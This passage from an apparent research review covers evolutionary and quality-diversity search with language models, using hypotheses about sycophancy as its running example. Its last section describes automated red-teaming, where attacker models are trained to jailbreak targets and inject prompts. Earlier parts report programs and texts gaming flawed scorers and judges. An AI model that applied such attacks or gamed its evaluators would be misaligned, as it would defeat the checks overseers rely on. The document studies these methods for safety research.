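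This is striking evidence that optimizing for a score can prevent a search from achieving a high one, but the maze suits novelty search unusually well. The walls limit where a robot can finish, and the goal is one of those places, so a search that keeps finding new places will probably reach it. There are far more possible wrong explanations of sycophancy than places to finish in the maze, so a search that rewarded only difference could keep producing absurd explanations or, if it measured distance with embeddings, new wordings of an old one. Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search for problems with misleading scores and natural limits on what a candidate can do.

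### Separate islands

Another approach still selects candidates by quality but splits the population into groups, called islands, that evolve separately. If one island converges on a poor idea, the search can continue in the others.

In FunSearch, each island starts with a copy of the same program, and variants stay on their parents' island. Every four hours, the software empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This gives promising lines more time, but resets can only reduce the number of separate lines of descent. With ten islands, at most five lines remain after the first reset.

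Separate islands can also converge on the same hypothesis, because nothing in the method makes them differ. If each of four islands had an independent 80% chance of settling on the rater hypothesis, all four would do so 41% of the time. Exchanging candidates can make this worse when some islands select more strictly than others. Wang and colleagues point out that most candidates from a lenient island would be eliminated on a strict one, while candidates from the strict island could take over the lenient one. They therefore use an exchange rule adapted from a sampling method called parallel tempering.

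FunSearch has a second safeguard that may be more useful for hypotheses. Within each island, it groups programs that get identical scores on every test input, then chooses a group before choosing a program from it. This keeps near-copies of one program from being chosen as parents too often. A hypothesis search could similarly group explanations that predict the same results for a fixed list of experiments, so that thirty wordings of the rater hypothesis would count as one candidate.

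### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for the best candidate of each kind, with the kinds defined in advance or learned. The best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Before starting, the user chooses a quality score and one or more descriptors, which are features that decide what kind of candidate something is. Dividing each descriptor into ranges or categories gives a grid of cells, and the stored candidates in this grid form the archive. The algorithm then works as follows:

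1. Generate some initial candidates, score them and work out their descriptors.
2. Put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep only the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, giving every occupied cell the same chance, and use its occupant as the parent.
4. Make a variant of the parent.
5. Score the variant and work out its descriptors, which may put it in a different cell from its parent.
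6. If that cell is empty, store the variant. If the variant scores higher than the occupant, replace the occupant. Otherwise, discard the variant.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the budget runs out, then return the whole archive.

Candidates compete only within a cell. If the hypotheses scoring 0.8 and 0.7 belong to different cells, both survive and are equally likely to become parents, however many rounds pass.

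A candidate that is mediocre overall can also lead to an excellent one in another cell. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of good solutions in a neural-network problem, they found long paths through many parts of the grid. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better solutions than a conventional evolutionary search, even when only the single best solutions were compared. Mouret and Clune described these experiments as preliminary.

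Many recent systems combine designs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) runs several islands, each with its own MAP-Elites grid, and periodically shares each island's best candidates with its neighbours.

### A small archive for the sycophancy question

Suppose a researcher sorts explanations of sycophancy into 12 cells, one for each combination of four mechanisms and three settings. A judge model scores each explanation from 0 to 1 for how clearly it describes the mechanism and how well its proposed experiment would test it. The archive starts with three filled cells. The rater hypothesis scores 0.80 for stated false claims and 0.55 for the "Are you sure?" setting, and a rough version of the context hypothesis scores 0.50 for stated false claims.

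Five variants then arrive:

1. From the 0.80 rater hypothesis, the model produces one about an automated judge that rewards supportiveness. It scores 0.60 and fills an empty cell.
2. From the same parent, the model produces the rater hypothesis in new words. It scores 0.75, less than the occupant's 0.80, so the software discards it.
3. From the context hypothesis, the model produces a version with an experiment that varies only who makes the false claim. It scores 0.70 and replaces its parent.
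4. From that new occupant, the model proposes that claims repeated over a long conversation gain weight as they accumulate in the context. The experiment is vague and the score is 0.40, but the cell is empty, so the software keeps it.
5. From the 0.55 rater hypothesis, the model proposes that a stored profile of the user makes it accept false claims that match the profile. This scores 0.65 and belongs in an empty cell. However, the judge files it under over-weighted context, because a profile is also text in the context. The occupant there scores 0.70, so the software discards the new hypothesis.

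| Mechanism | User states a false claim | User asks "Are you sure?" | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.80 | 0.55 | empty |
| Automated judge | 0.60 (new) | empty | empty |
| Over-weighted context | 0.70 (was 0.50) | empty | 0.40 (new) |
| User profile | empty | empty | empty |

The fourth variant shows the benefit of the archive. Under the plain selection described above, the ratio of the 0.80 hypothesis to the fourth variant would grow 55-fold every round. The archive keeps the fourth variant, so a later variant can improve its experiment. The fifth variant shows that the archive protects a new mechanism only if the judge recognizes it as new.

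### Archive coverage and QD score

Archive coverage is the number of occupied cells divided by the total number of cells. It rises from 3/12 (25%) to 5/12 (42%). Mouret and Clune instead divide by the number of cells that can be filled, because some combinations of height and weight may be impossible for a robot. This adjustment rarely matters with text, because a language model can write something for almost any combination. High coverage is therefore easier to reach and less meaningful with hypotheses than with robots.

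Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, use a measure that includes quality. The QD score adds up the best quality in every cell, counting empty cells as zero:

QD score = Σ Q(i).

In the example, the QD score rises from 1.85 to 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.40 = 3.05. If the judge had classified the fifth variant correctly, coverage would be 50% and the QD score would be 3.70.

Coverage alone can be misleading. In one of Pugh, Soros and Stanley's mazes, three MAP-Elites runs filled all 1,024 cells but had QD scores of only 41% to 77% of the maximum. Many of their cells contained robots that drove around in a dead end. A QD score can mislead too, because ten poor hypotheses scoring 0.30 each would add up to 3.0, almost the same as the five in the example. Researchers should report both figures, and the scores in individual cells if there are few enough.

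Donaghy and Rastogi found that the two measures gave conflicting results in an experiment with Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other. They gave each arrangement about the same total number of model calls.

| Models making the variants | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|
| One search with one model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four linked searches with the same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
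| Four linked searches with different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Four copies of a model covered slightly fewer cells than a single search but filled them with better programs. Four different models did best on both measures, which is surprising because combining models added little variety to research proposals. This may be because the searches exchanged their best programs after every round, so each model could build on candidates it would not have written. These results come from only one game, and a chart caption in the paper contradicts them by giving the highest QD score to the four copies.

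Both measures also depend on where the user draws the cell boundaries, and finer divisions raise the maximum QD score. Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) propose alternatives that don't divide the descriptor space into cells. For a grid of named mechanisms, fixing the grid before comparing methods is simpler.

### Language models as judges of quality and kind

Early quality-diversity searches used descriptors that software could calculate, such as a robot's height. But nobody has a formula for whether a story is a romance or which mechanism a hypothesis proposes. Bradley, Dai and colleagues solved this in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) by using language models for all three parts of the search: making variants, judging their quality and working out their descriptors.

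One of Bradley and colleagues' tasks was to write stories about a spy and a politician. To make a variant, the software put existing stories into the prompt and had the model write another. It then asked a judge model whether the result was a good story on this topic, and computed the quality score from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". It obtained the descriptor in the same way, by asking whether the story was closer to romance or horror. Equal changes in these probabilities didn't correspond to equal changes in the text, so Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower near the two extremes.

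The search clearly beat four simpler methods at writing stories and opinion pieces when the judge model scored the results. But the same judge had guided the search, which gave the search an advantage. When people assessed a sample without knowing its source, the search's QD score was 0.772. The simplest method, which used the same three examples in every prompt, scored 0.767 and had a higher average quality rating (4.13 versus 3.90). The test was small, with members of the research team and selected colleagues as assessors, but it gives little reason to think the search was worth the extra effort for these tasks.

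A search that kept only the texts with the highest quality scores did worse in the human assessment, with a QD score of 0.650. This fits the prediction that selecting for quality alone removes variety.

Bradley and colleagues also had GPT-4 write poems in five genres and five tones. After 200 rounds, the search had a QD score of 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without instructions about genre or tone. A stronger baseline, asking directly for a poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone, did about as well as the best version of the search, although the search did better with an older version of GPT-4.

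The poem result raises a serious objection to using MAP-Elites with language models. Mouret and Clune say the algorithm is unnecessary if one can move directly to any chosen cell. A robot designer usually can't do that, but a researcher can ask a model for an explanation based on over-weighted context in long conversations. Twelve direct requests are therefore the right baseline for the sycophancy archive. The search would have to produce better hypotheses than those requests, for example by carrying a clever experiment from one mechanism to another.

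Judges' errors are also more harmful in an archive than in a single batch, because the archive keeps the highest score ever given in each cell. Suppose a cell receives 20 hypotheses that all deserve 0.60, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 0.79. A later hypothesis that deserves 0.70 would lose to that score about four times in five. Bradley and colleagues saw signs of a related problem when the judge's scores agreed less well with human ratings at the very top of the range. They suspected that some texts had exploited the judge.

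A partial remedy is to score the occupants again from time to time, as Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) do in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*. Rescoring removes candidates that scored well by luck, but not those that exploit a consistent weakness in the judge. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several judge models, which would help if the models have different weaknesses.

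The judge's errors about mechanism can raise coverage by filling an empty cell when the search has found nothing new. Suppose the judge files 5% of rewordings of the rater hypothesis under "automated judge". After 50 rewordings, there is a 92% chance that at least one has landed in that row. The risk is real, given how often judges missed the assigned persuasion tactic in the sycophancy prompts discussed earlier. People should read at least one hypothesis in each cell before reporting coverage.

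### Who chooses the descriptors?

A search preserves only the kinds of variety that its descriptors capture. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for programs that rank documents, uses two descriptors: code length and how much a program's text differs from that of other programs. Both are easy to calculate, but an archive of hypotheses sorted this way could fill up with short and long versions of the rater explanation.

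Even a descriptor that captures the right kind of variety can make a search worse. Pugh, Soros and Stanley wanted robots that took different routes through a maze, so they described each route by the direction the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run. This descriptor worked well in an easy maze. In two harder mazes, searches that used it were worse at reaching the goal than a search that rewarded only closeness to the goal. Facing a new direction rarely brought a robot nearer to the goal, but finishing in a new place often did. In the hardest maze, searches based on where the robot finished even collected a better set of routes than those based on direction.

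They solved this by using both descriptors at once. The best version, a form of novelty search, was among the top methods in all three mazes. MAP-Elites can also use both descriptors by keeping two archives and considering every variant for both. For sycophancy, one archive could sort hypotheses by mechanism and the other by the results they predict for a set of experiments.

Pugh, Soros and Stanley also tried keeping two candidates in each cell. A variant that scored below the occupant had a 30% chance of taking the second slot. When the descriptor was the final position, this did significantly better than keeping one candidate in both harder mazes. There is a further reason to keep several hypotheses per cell, because the one the judge rates highest may turn out to be false.

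Extra places don't help if the grid lacks an important axis. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. The sycophancy grid similarly has no row for the hypothesis that the assistant rarely disagrees in the fine-tuning examples. A judge that must choose one of the four mechanisms might file this hypothesis under human raters, where it would need a score above 0.80 to be kept. Coverage could reach 100%, with all 12 cells full, even though a plausible cause was missing.

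A language model can suggest descriptors, but *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) warns that descriptors that improve the search are hard to find, even though it is easy to get ones that seem relevant. Another option is to learn descriptors from data. Guo and colleagues cite *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) as showing that this can work for generative models. Guo and colleagues combine text embeddings with explicit features, such as whether a program uses loops or recursion. They report 46% higher coverage than the method of Bradley and colleagues, but they also changed how the search makes variants, so the gain may not come from the descriptors. Learned descriptors could also bring back the problem that embeddings partly measure phrasing.

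Adding every axis that might matter soon requires too many evaluations. Three more axes with five categories each would turn 12 cells into 1,500, and *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) notes that MAP-Elites already needs many evaluations. One alternative is to fix the number of cells by choosing a set of central points and assigning each candidate to the nearest one. *CodeEvolve* (2025) found that this worked better than a regular grid on its test problem. The user still has to choose which features to use when measuring distance.

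For a small archive of hypotheses, an easier precaution is to add an "other mechanisms" row whose cells can each hold many candidates, so the judge doesn't have to force an unfamiliar idea into an existing row. A researcher can read these candidates regularly and give a mechanism its own row when it appears more than once.

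## Search experiments in science and engineering

Population-based search is easiest to test on tasks with a score that software can calculate, such as how tightly a program packs circles or how well an equation fits measurements. Researchers can give several methods the same budget and compare what each one finds. Most of these experiments report only the best score, but safety researchers also need to know how varied the good solutions are.

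### EvoDiverse: a cold population and a hot one

Strict selection improves candidates quickly but soon leaves copies of one idea, while lenient selection keeps variety but improves candidates less. In EvoDiverse, Wang and colleagues run a population under each at the same time on the same problem. The software selects a candidate with score s with probability proportional to exp(βs). The "cold" population has a large β, which makes selection strict, and the "hot" population has a small one. Temperature has the same mathematical meaning as before, with β equal to 1/T, but here it controls which candidates survive rather than which tokens the model samples.

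The earlier selection example corresponds to β = 10, which favours a score of 0.80 over one of 0.70 by 2.7 to 1. With β = 2, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. The populations can also use different prompts. In the chemistry experiments, the hot population used a prompt for structurally diverse molecules, and the cold population used one for refinements of known good molecules.

The two populations also exchange candidates, using a rule from parallel tempering, a sampling method from statistical physics. The rule treats each population as a sample from a distribution in which

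p(x) ∝ exp(ξβs(x)),

where ξ stands for how far the search has already narrowed. The software takes one candidate from each population and compares how probable the pair would be after a swap with how probable it is now. The ratio simplifies to

a = exp[ξ(β_cold − β_hot)(s_hot − s_cold)],

and the software makes the swap with probability min(1, a).

Suppose the candidates for a swap are the rater hypothesis from the cold population, scoring 0.80, and the context hypothesis from the hot population, scoring 0.70. With β at 10 and 2 and ξ at 1, the exponent is 8 × (−0.10) = −0.8, so the swap probability a is 0.45. If they swap, the context hypothesis moves to the cold population, where the search concentrates on refining it, and the rater hypothesis moves to the hot one instead of disappearing. A hot candidate scoring 0.85 would always swap with the rater hypothesis, and one scoring 0.30 would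 swap only 2% of the time.

Nobody knows the true value of ξ, because it depends on the model, the prompt and the stage of the search. So the software adjusts ξ during the run to keep the share of accepted swaps roughly constant, for example between 30% and 50%.

Wang and colleagues tested EvoDiverse on three kinds of task. The first was to design molecules that a predictor rates as likely to inhibit JNK3 or GSK3β, two drug-target proteins. The second was to find equations that fit scientific data, and the third was to write a program that packs 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Within each task, every method could evaluate the same number of candidates, which was 10,000 molecules for the first task and 1,000 programs for each of the other two.

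| Task and measure | Standard evolutionary search | Isolated populations | One population, hotter model | EvoDiverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JNK3, average of ten good, varied molecules | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| GSK3β, same measure | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Physics equations, best accuracy | not compared | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Biology equations, best accuracy | not compared | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
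| Chemistry equations, best accuracy | not compared | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Materials equations, best accuracy | not compared | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Circle packing, best sum of radii | 2.499 | 2.411 | not compared | 2.546 |
| Circle packing, diversity of programs | 0.61 | 0.76 | not compared | 0.78 |

EvoDiverse had the best quality score on every task except GSK3β, where two isolated populations did slightly better. Its lead over the isolated populations on JNK3 is within the margin of error. Raising the model's sampling temperature was the worst option for molecules, which fits the earlier evidence that higher temperatures produce errors along with variety.

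The results on variety are positive but less impressive. For JNK3, about 90 of EvoDiverse's candidates passed a selection rule that accounts for diversity, compared with about 50 for standard evolutionary search. For equations, the average embedding distance between programs was only 4% to 13% higher than under the better alternative. In circle packing, two populations that frequently copied candidates to each other became nearly identical, and their diversity fell to 0.48. Isolated populations stayed varied but found poor solutions. This supports controlled exchange, although the comparisons don't separate the effect of the swap rule from the effects of looser selection or different prompts.

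Two populations also have to share one budget, and the swap rule is sensitive to the scale of the scores. For equations, the rule became stable only after Wang and colleagues took the logarithm of the error. A researcher using a judge's scores from 0 to 1 would have to find a suitable scale by trial and error. The experiments lack a comparison with plain repeated sampling, because even the version with a higher sampling temperature is an evolutionary search.

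### What different models add

EvoDiverse uses one model for both populations. In the Core War experiment by Donaghy and Rastogi, four different models filled far more cells than four copies of one model. Mixing models may have helped because the searches sent each other more programs of kinds the recipient lacked. With four different models, 42% to 48% of the programs that a search received from the others belonged in a cell that its own archive had not filled. With copies of one model, the figure was 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9% to 14% for the other three models.

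The final programs also fought programs written by people, which had played no part in the search. For all four models, working in the mixed group gave the highest average share of wins and ties. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share was 85% in the mixed group, 83% with three copies of itself and 78% alone. With so few runs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The archive results for four copies also seem to be averages over several models, so they don't show whether the mixed group would beat four copies of the best model.

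### Fork-and-Flush and idea basins

Agents that work alone for a long time also tend to stay with one kind of idea. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied this at Microsoft Research with 13 long tasks, including designing a very small image classifier and locating a source of groundwater contamination. The agent spends several hours or days writing a solution, submitting it for a score and revising it. On one programming task, eight runs from the same starting point finished with best scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and large gaps remained even after much more computing.

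To see what the agents were exploring, Cai and colleagues had a model rewrite each submission as a description of how it works. The model then judged which of two submissions was more similar in approach to a third. The researchers used many such judgments to draw a two-dimensional map of the submissions. Each run's submissions mostly stayed in one region, which the researchers call an idea basin. Such maps can mislead, as the time metaphors showed, but across five tasks this one matched an average of 85% of the judgments held back from making it, compared with 56% for a rule based only on which run each submission came from.

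Their remedy is to branch the run periodically ("fork") and clear the chat history ("flush"):

1. Start four agents from nothing, give each about 6% of the budget and keep the one with the best score.
2. Let that agent continue alone until the run has used a third of its budget.
3. Copy its files to four new agents that have no chat history, give each another 6% or so, and keep the best.
4. Let the winner continue alone. Repeat step 3 after two-thirds of the budget, then let the new winner use what remains.

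The software uses about 72% of the budget on the twelve short branches and discards nine of them. The method still did much better than alternatives given the same budget. The table shows average scores after Cai and colleagues rescaled each task's scores to run from 0 to 1.

| | All 13 tasks | 11 tasks used for ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four separate runs | 0.54 | not reported |
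| Clearing the history only | not tested | 0.55 |
| Branching only | not tested | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-Flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Branching and clearing each helped, and together they helped slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. Clearing the history is especially attractive because it adds almost no overhead. The agents already replaced old parts of their chat with summaries occasionally, but this had not been enough to get them out of a basin.

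Fork-and-Flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a cryptanalysis problem, where a single uninterrupted run averaged 155.3 and Fork-and-Flush 144.6. But rescaling can make very different gains look alike. Fork-and-Flush doubled the single run's average on one task, from 24.6 to 49.5, and raised it only from 72.59 to 72.81 on another. Each method also had only four or five runs per task.

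Giving a new agent a clean history doesn't guarantee a new idea. In one run on a shape-packing task, three of the four new agents made only small changes to the solution they had inherited. The fourth moved to a different basin with its first submission, a jump 43 times as large as a typical step in a single run. On a map drawn with another technique, the jump was only about 10 times as large, but the pattern was the same. The run finished with 93.9 points, against a median of 84.6 for single runs.

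Fork-and-Flush explores more ideas than a single run but keeps only the best branch after each round, so a run that has visited four basins ends with a solution from one of them. This makes sense when the score is reliable and the user needs one program. A researcher trying to explain a model failure would want to keep the best result from every basin, which would turn the method into a small quality-diversity search.

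Branching also needs attempts that differ. Cai and colleagues tested when attempts differ by giving three small models logic puzzles of increasing size. Runs of the same model agreed when the puzzles were easy and when they were far too hard for it. They differed most when the model's improvement over random guessing was about half that of a strong conventional solver.

### Does reducing variety make agents worse?

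The experiments so far changed the search method and then measured the scores. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) instead changed the variety of ideas directly. They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions in which an agent can earn a medal by scoring as well as strong human entrants.

The study began with 11,000 runs by agents based on six language models. For each agent, it recorded which kinds of machine-learning model appeared in the first five ideas for each competition, and computed the entropy of that distribution. Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. The three stronger language models used an average of 3.5 different architectures in five ideas, and the three weaker ones used 2.8. This correlation is weak evidence that variety helps, because a more capable model might have more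 varied ideas and also write better code.

The controlled experiment is more informative. Two agents based on DeepSeek-R1 attempted 22 of the competitions, first with the usual instructions to vary their ideas and then with instructions to propose similar ones. When told to propose similar ideas, an agent used no more than two architectures in its first five ideas in 70% of competitions, up from 40%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points for one agent and 8.4 for the other.

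About half of that fall came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same model, T5, and running out of time. Agents with the usual instructions sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. At least part of the benefit of variety was therefore that agents had alternatives when they couldn't implement an idea, and this may matter less as agents become better programmers.

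When the researchers removed the requests for variety from the agent's usual instructions, they also removed the advice to start with a simple idea and make later ones more complex. Some of the lost medals may be due to this second change. The experiment also reduced variety below its normal level, so it doesn't show that increasing variety above that level would win more medals. When the researchers tried to control variety with temperature instead, the medal rate did not change noticeably.

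### How much better is evolution than simple sampling?

An evolutionary search can look impressive if nobody checks what the same model would find without it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes this check with two simple methods. Repeated sampling keeps the best program the model writes. Sequential conditioned sampling generates a batch of programs, picks at random from those that ran successfully, and shows these to the model when it writes the next batch. The model can then build on earlier programs, but the method never selects them by score.

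| Tasks | Budget for each method | Compared with | Repeated sampling matched or beat it | Conditioned sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine maths problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten optimization problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE, an agent that searches a tree of programs | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

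Repeated sampling did surprisingly well on the first two sets of tasks and clearly worse on the competitions, where the agent has to find and fix problems in its code. The maths result is based on only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, but repeated sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 in circle packing, well above EvoDiverse's 2.546. This shows why the EvoDiverse experiments needed a repeated-sampling baseline, but it doesn't show that sampling is the better method, because the models and budgets differed.

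Gideoni and colleagues found that the way people set up the problem could matter more than the search. In one maths problem, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

Even a comparison with equal numbers of candidates can favour evolutionary search over repeated sampling, because evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs and so use more tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026) measured the difference using 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in evolutionary search and 4,100 to 6,000 in repeated sampling, so the tokens used for one evolved program could produce almost six independent ones.

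With equal token budgets, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, including one where sampling was about 1% ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. This problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. In Gideoni and colleagues' results, both methods that built on earlier programs also beat repeated sampling on this problem. Small edits to a good program seem to keep improving the result there, whereas fresh attempts were nearly as good on the other four tasks.

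These margins may understate what evolution can do. Repeated sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks when the comparison ended, while the evolutionary searches were still improving. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern with programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. With 64 candidates per run, evolution kept improving, but prompting alone gained little after the first few draws. That comparison measured the search budget in candidates rather than tokens, so it probably favored evolution.

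Even if building on earlier programs helps, it is unclear whether a search needs a varied population. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept only the best program so far and asked the model for many edits to it. With equal numbers of model calls, this beat repeated sampling on circle packing, where it set a published record by a tiny margin. On a problem posed by Erdős, it found the best single solution among the methods the paper compared, though another system had already published a slightly better one. It made no significant difference on a problem about sets of integers. Beck and colleagues also tried adding several mechanisms to encourage diversity and found them all unnecessary.

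In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) started from a similar greedy search and added the parts of larger systems one at a time. They generated more than 3.1 million candidates across 12 combinations of model and maths problem. Keeping a larger archive made no significant difference by itself. Occasionally returning to a random earlier program helped in some cases and hurt in others. Versions with MAP-Elites and several islands generally ranked below simpler ones, and no version was reliably best.

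The ranking of methods can also depend on how many times researchers run each one. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-transfer task on which one system ranked last of three with a single run, but first when judged by the best of forty runs. Many published comparisons use only one to three runs.

These results are strong evidence that repeated sampling or simple hill-climbing is often enough to find one good program. They are much weaker evidence about finding many different good programs, because all of these comparisons judged methods by their best scores, so a method that kept finding the same excellent solution would still do very well.

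### Searching for hypotheses without a reliable score

Selecting candidates by a flawed score can badly distort a search's results. In one task studied by Oved and colleagues, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions. The top program scheduled only three, but the scoring software didn't detect this and gave it five times the baseline's score. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick, as did more than a third of all candidates. Once the researchers excluded such programs, the search system used in that run beat repeated sampling by 2% rather than 406%. The researchers could find the fault by rerunning the programs, which isn't possible with written hypotheses. If a judge gives higher scores to confident explanations with technical vocabulary, these could fill the population without anyone noticing.

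Noisy scores cause a milder version of the problem, even when they are unbiased. When Gideoni and colleagues compared methods for designing question-answering systems, every search method chose designs that had scored well by luck on a small test. On new questions, all of these designs did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers. The researchers recommend a quick first test for every candidate and a more thorough one for the top fifth. For hypotheses, a judge model could do the first test and a real experiment the second. Testing the best hypothesis for each mechanism would be safer than testing the top fifth overall, which might all name the same cause.

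The same concern applies to keeping only the best branch. If one of four explanations of sycophancy is right and a judge can't tell which, keeping only the judge's favourite discards the right one 75% of the time. EvoDiverse's swaps discard less because they move candidates instead of deleting them, but the method still selects by score in both populations.

Of these methods, using several models and starting new sessions without the old chat history should transfer most easily to safety research, because neither needs a score to produce variety. A researcher studying sycophancy could give each new session the experimental results but leave out earlier explanations of them. The shape-packing run suggests that inherited files can keep an agent producing similar solutions even when its chat history is empty, so notes that attribute sycophancy to human raters may well lead new sessions to repeat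 that explanation.

Some safety questions could also have a measurable score. Researchers could require each hypothesis to predict how often a model will agree with false claims under new conditions, such as when a claim comes from a stranger or is repeated three times. They would score each hypothesis by its prediction error, much as in the equation-discovery tasks, instead of rating its wording. This would make a search over hypotheses more like the experiments where evolutionary search has worked, though it is unknown whether repeated edits would improve hypotheses as steadily as they improve solutions to the Heilbronn problem.

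## Search experiments in red-teaming

Testing an attack takes seconds, whereas a hypothesis about a model failure can take weeks to test. Software sends a prompt to the target model, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. This quick score suits automated search, but it also encourages an attacker to repeat whatever works.

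### Why an attacker rewarded only for success repeats itself

A common way to train an attacker model is reinforcement learning with success as the only reward. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had an attacker write 16 attacks for each harmful behaviour. Each attack earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training then made each attack more or less likely according to

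(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a value of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Four rewordings of one trick get the same values as four different tricks. If all 16 succeed, every value is zero, so the values don't push an attacker with one reliable trick to look for another.

Training can also turn a small difference in success rate into a large difference in how often the model uses each trick. Under the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, Tava's penalty weight of 0.005 would multiply the odds of one trick over another by about 500 million if the first works 10 percentage points more often. Tava's method rescales the rewards, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but such a weak penalty is unlikely to keep the less successful trick in use.

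In three runs, Tava also trained the defending model to resist the attacks. After 24 attacker updates, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour had fallen to 61% to 63% of its original value, while the typical success rate during training had risen from 4% to 40%. The loss of variety took time, and in two runs variety first rose well above its starting level.

The defender could have caused the narrowing by learning to refuse some of the tricks. Tava (2026) tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* by training an attacker against a defender that never changed. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 50% of its variety, compared with 89% against a changing defender, so the changes seem to have delayed the narrowing. Attacks that resembled earlier successes had a success rate 10 to 15 percentage points higher than other attacks.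 Tava ran each condition only once, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

### Rewarding novelty

An obvious remedy is to pay the attacker for being different. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at OpenAI. They used a language model to produce thousands of attack goals, each with its own grading question, and trained the attacker to write several attacks in a row for each goal. Every attack after the first earned a novelty reward of

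1 − (similarity to the closest earlier attack).

The goals already varied by topic, so one version of the method removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goals and measured novelty in the remainder, which the researchers call style. They multiplied novelty by success. Ignoring the other parts of the reward, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 for success and 0.5 for novelty earns 0.30. They also had to penalize length, because the attacker could look more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

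The table gives results against GPT-4 Turbo, with ten attacks on each of 654 test goals. Diversity is average embedding distance. The figures for trained attackers are averages over three training runs.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Also penalized for resembling earlier batches ("curiosity") | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
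| Generated goals, one attack at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals and novelty reward | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Generated goals and style novelty reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Novelty rewards clearly increased measured diversity and modestly lowered the success rate. But these success rates count any unsafe response. When the researchers counted only responses that met the attacker's assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the attacker that wrote one attack at a time and 3% for the two with novelty rewards. The attackers had learned to trigger the general moderation filter, largely regardless of their assigned goals. The diversity figures can also be misleading, since the researchers read the curiosity method's attacks and found them fairly uniform.

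Beutel and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the target model reads, such as a web page. Here, an attack counted as a success only if it met its assigned goal. Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, but the style novelty reward raised style diversity only from 0.56 to 0.62, an increase smaller than the variation between runs.

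Later work has found similar limits. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on past attacks help at first but become less effective as training continues. Another approach, which *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) develops further, trains the attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Attacks that score 0.9 and 0.6 should then appear in a ratio of 3 to 2. However, this rule applies to individual prompts, not to the tricks they use. If one trick has 1,000 wordings and another has 10, and all of them are equally successful, the first trick should make up 99% of the output. This may partly explain why *Active Attacks* (2025) found that earlier training of this kind added variety mostly within a few easy types of attack.

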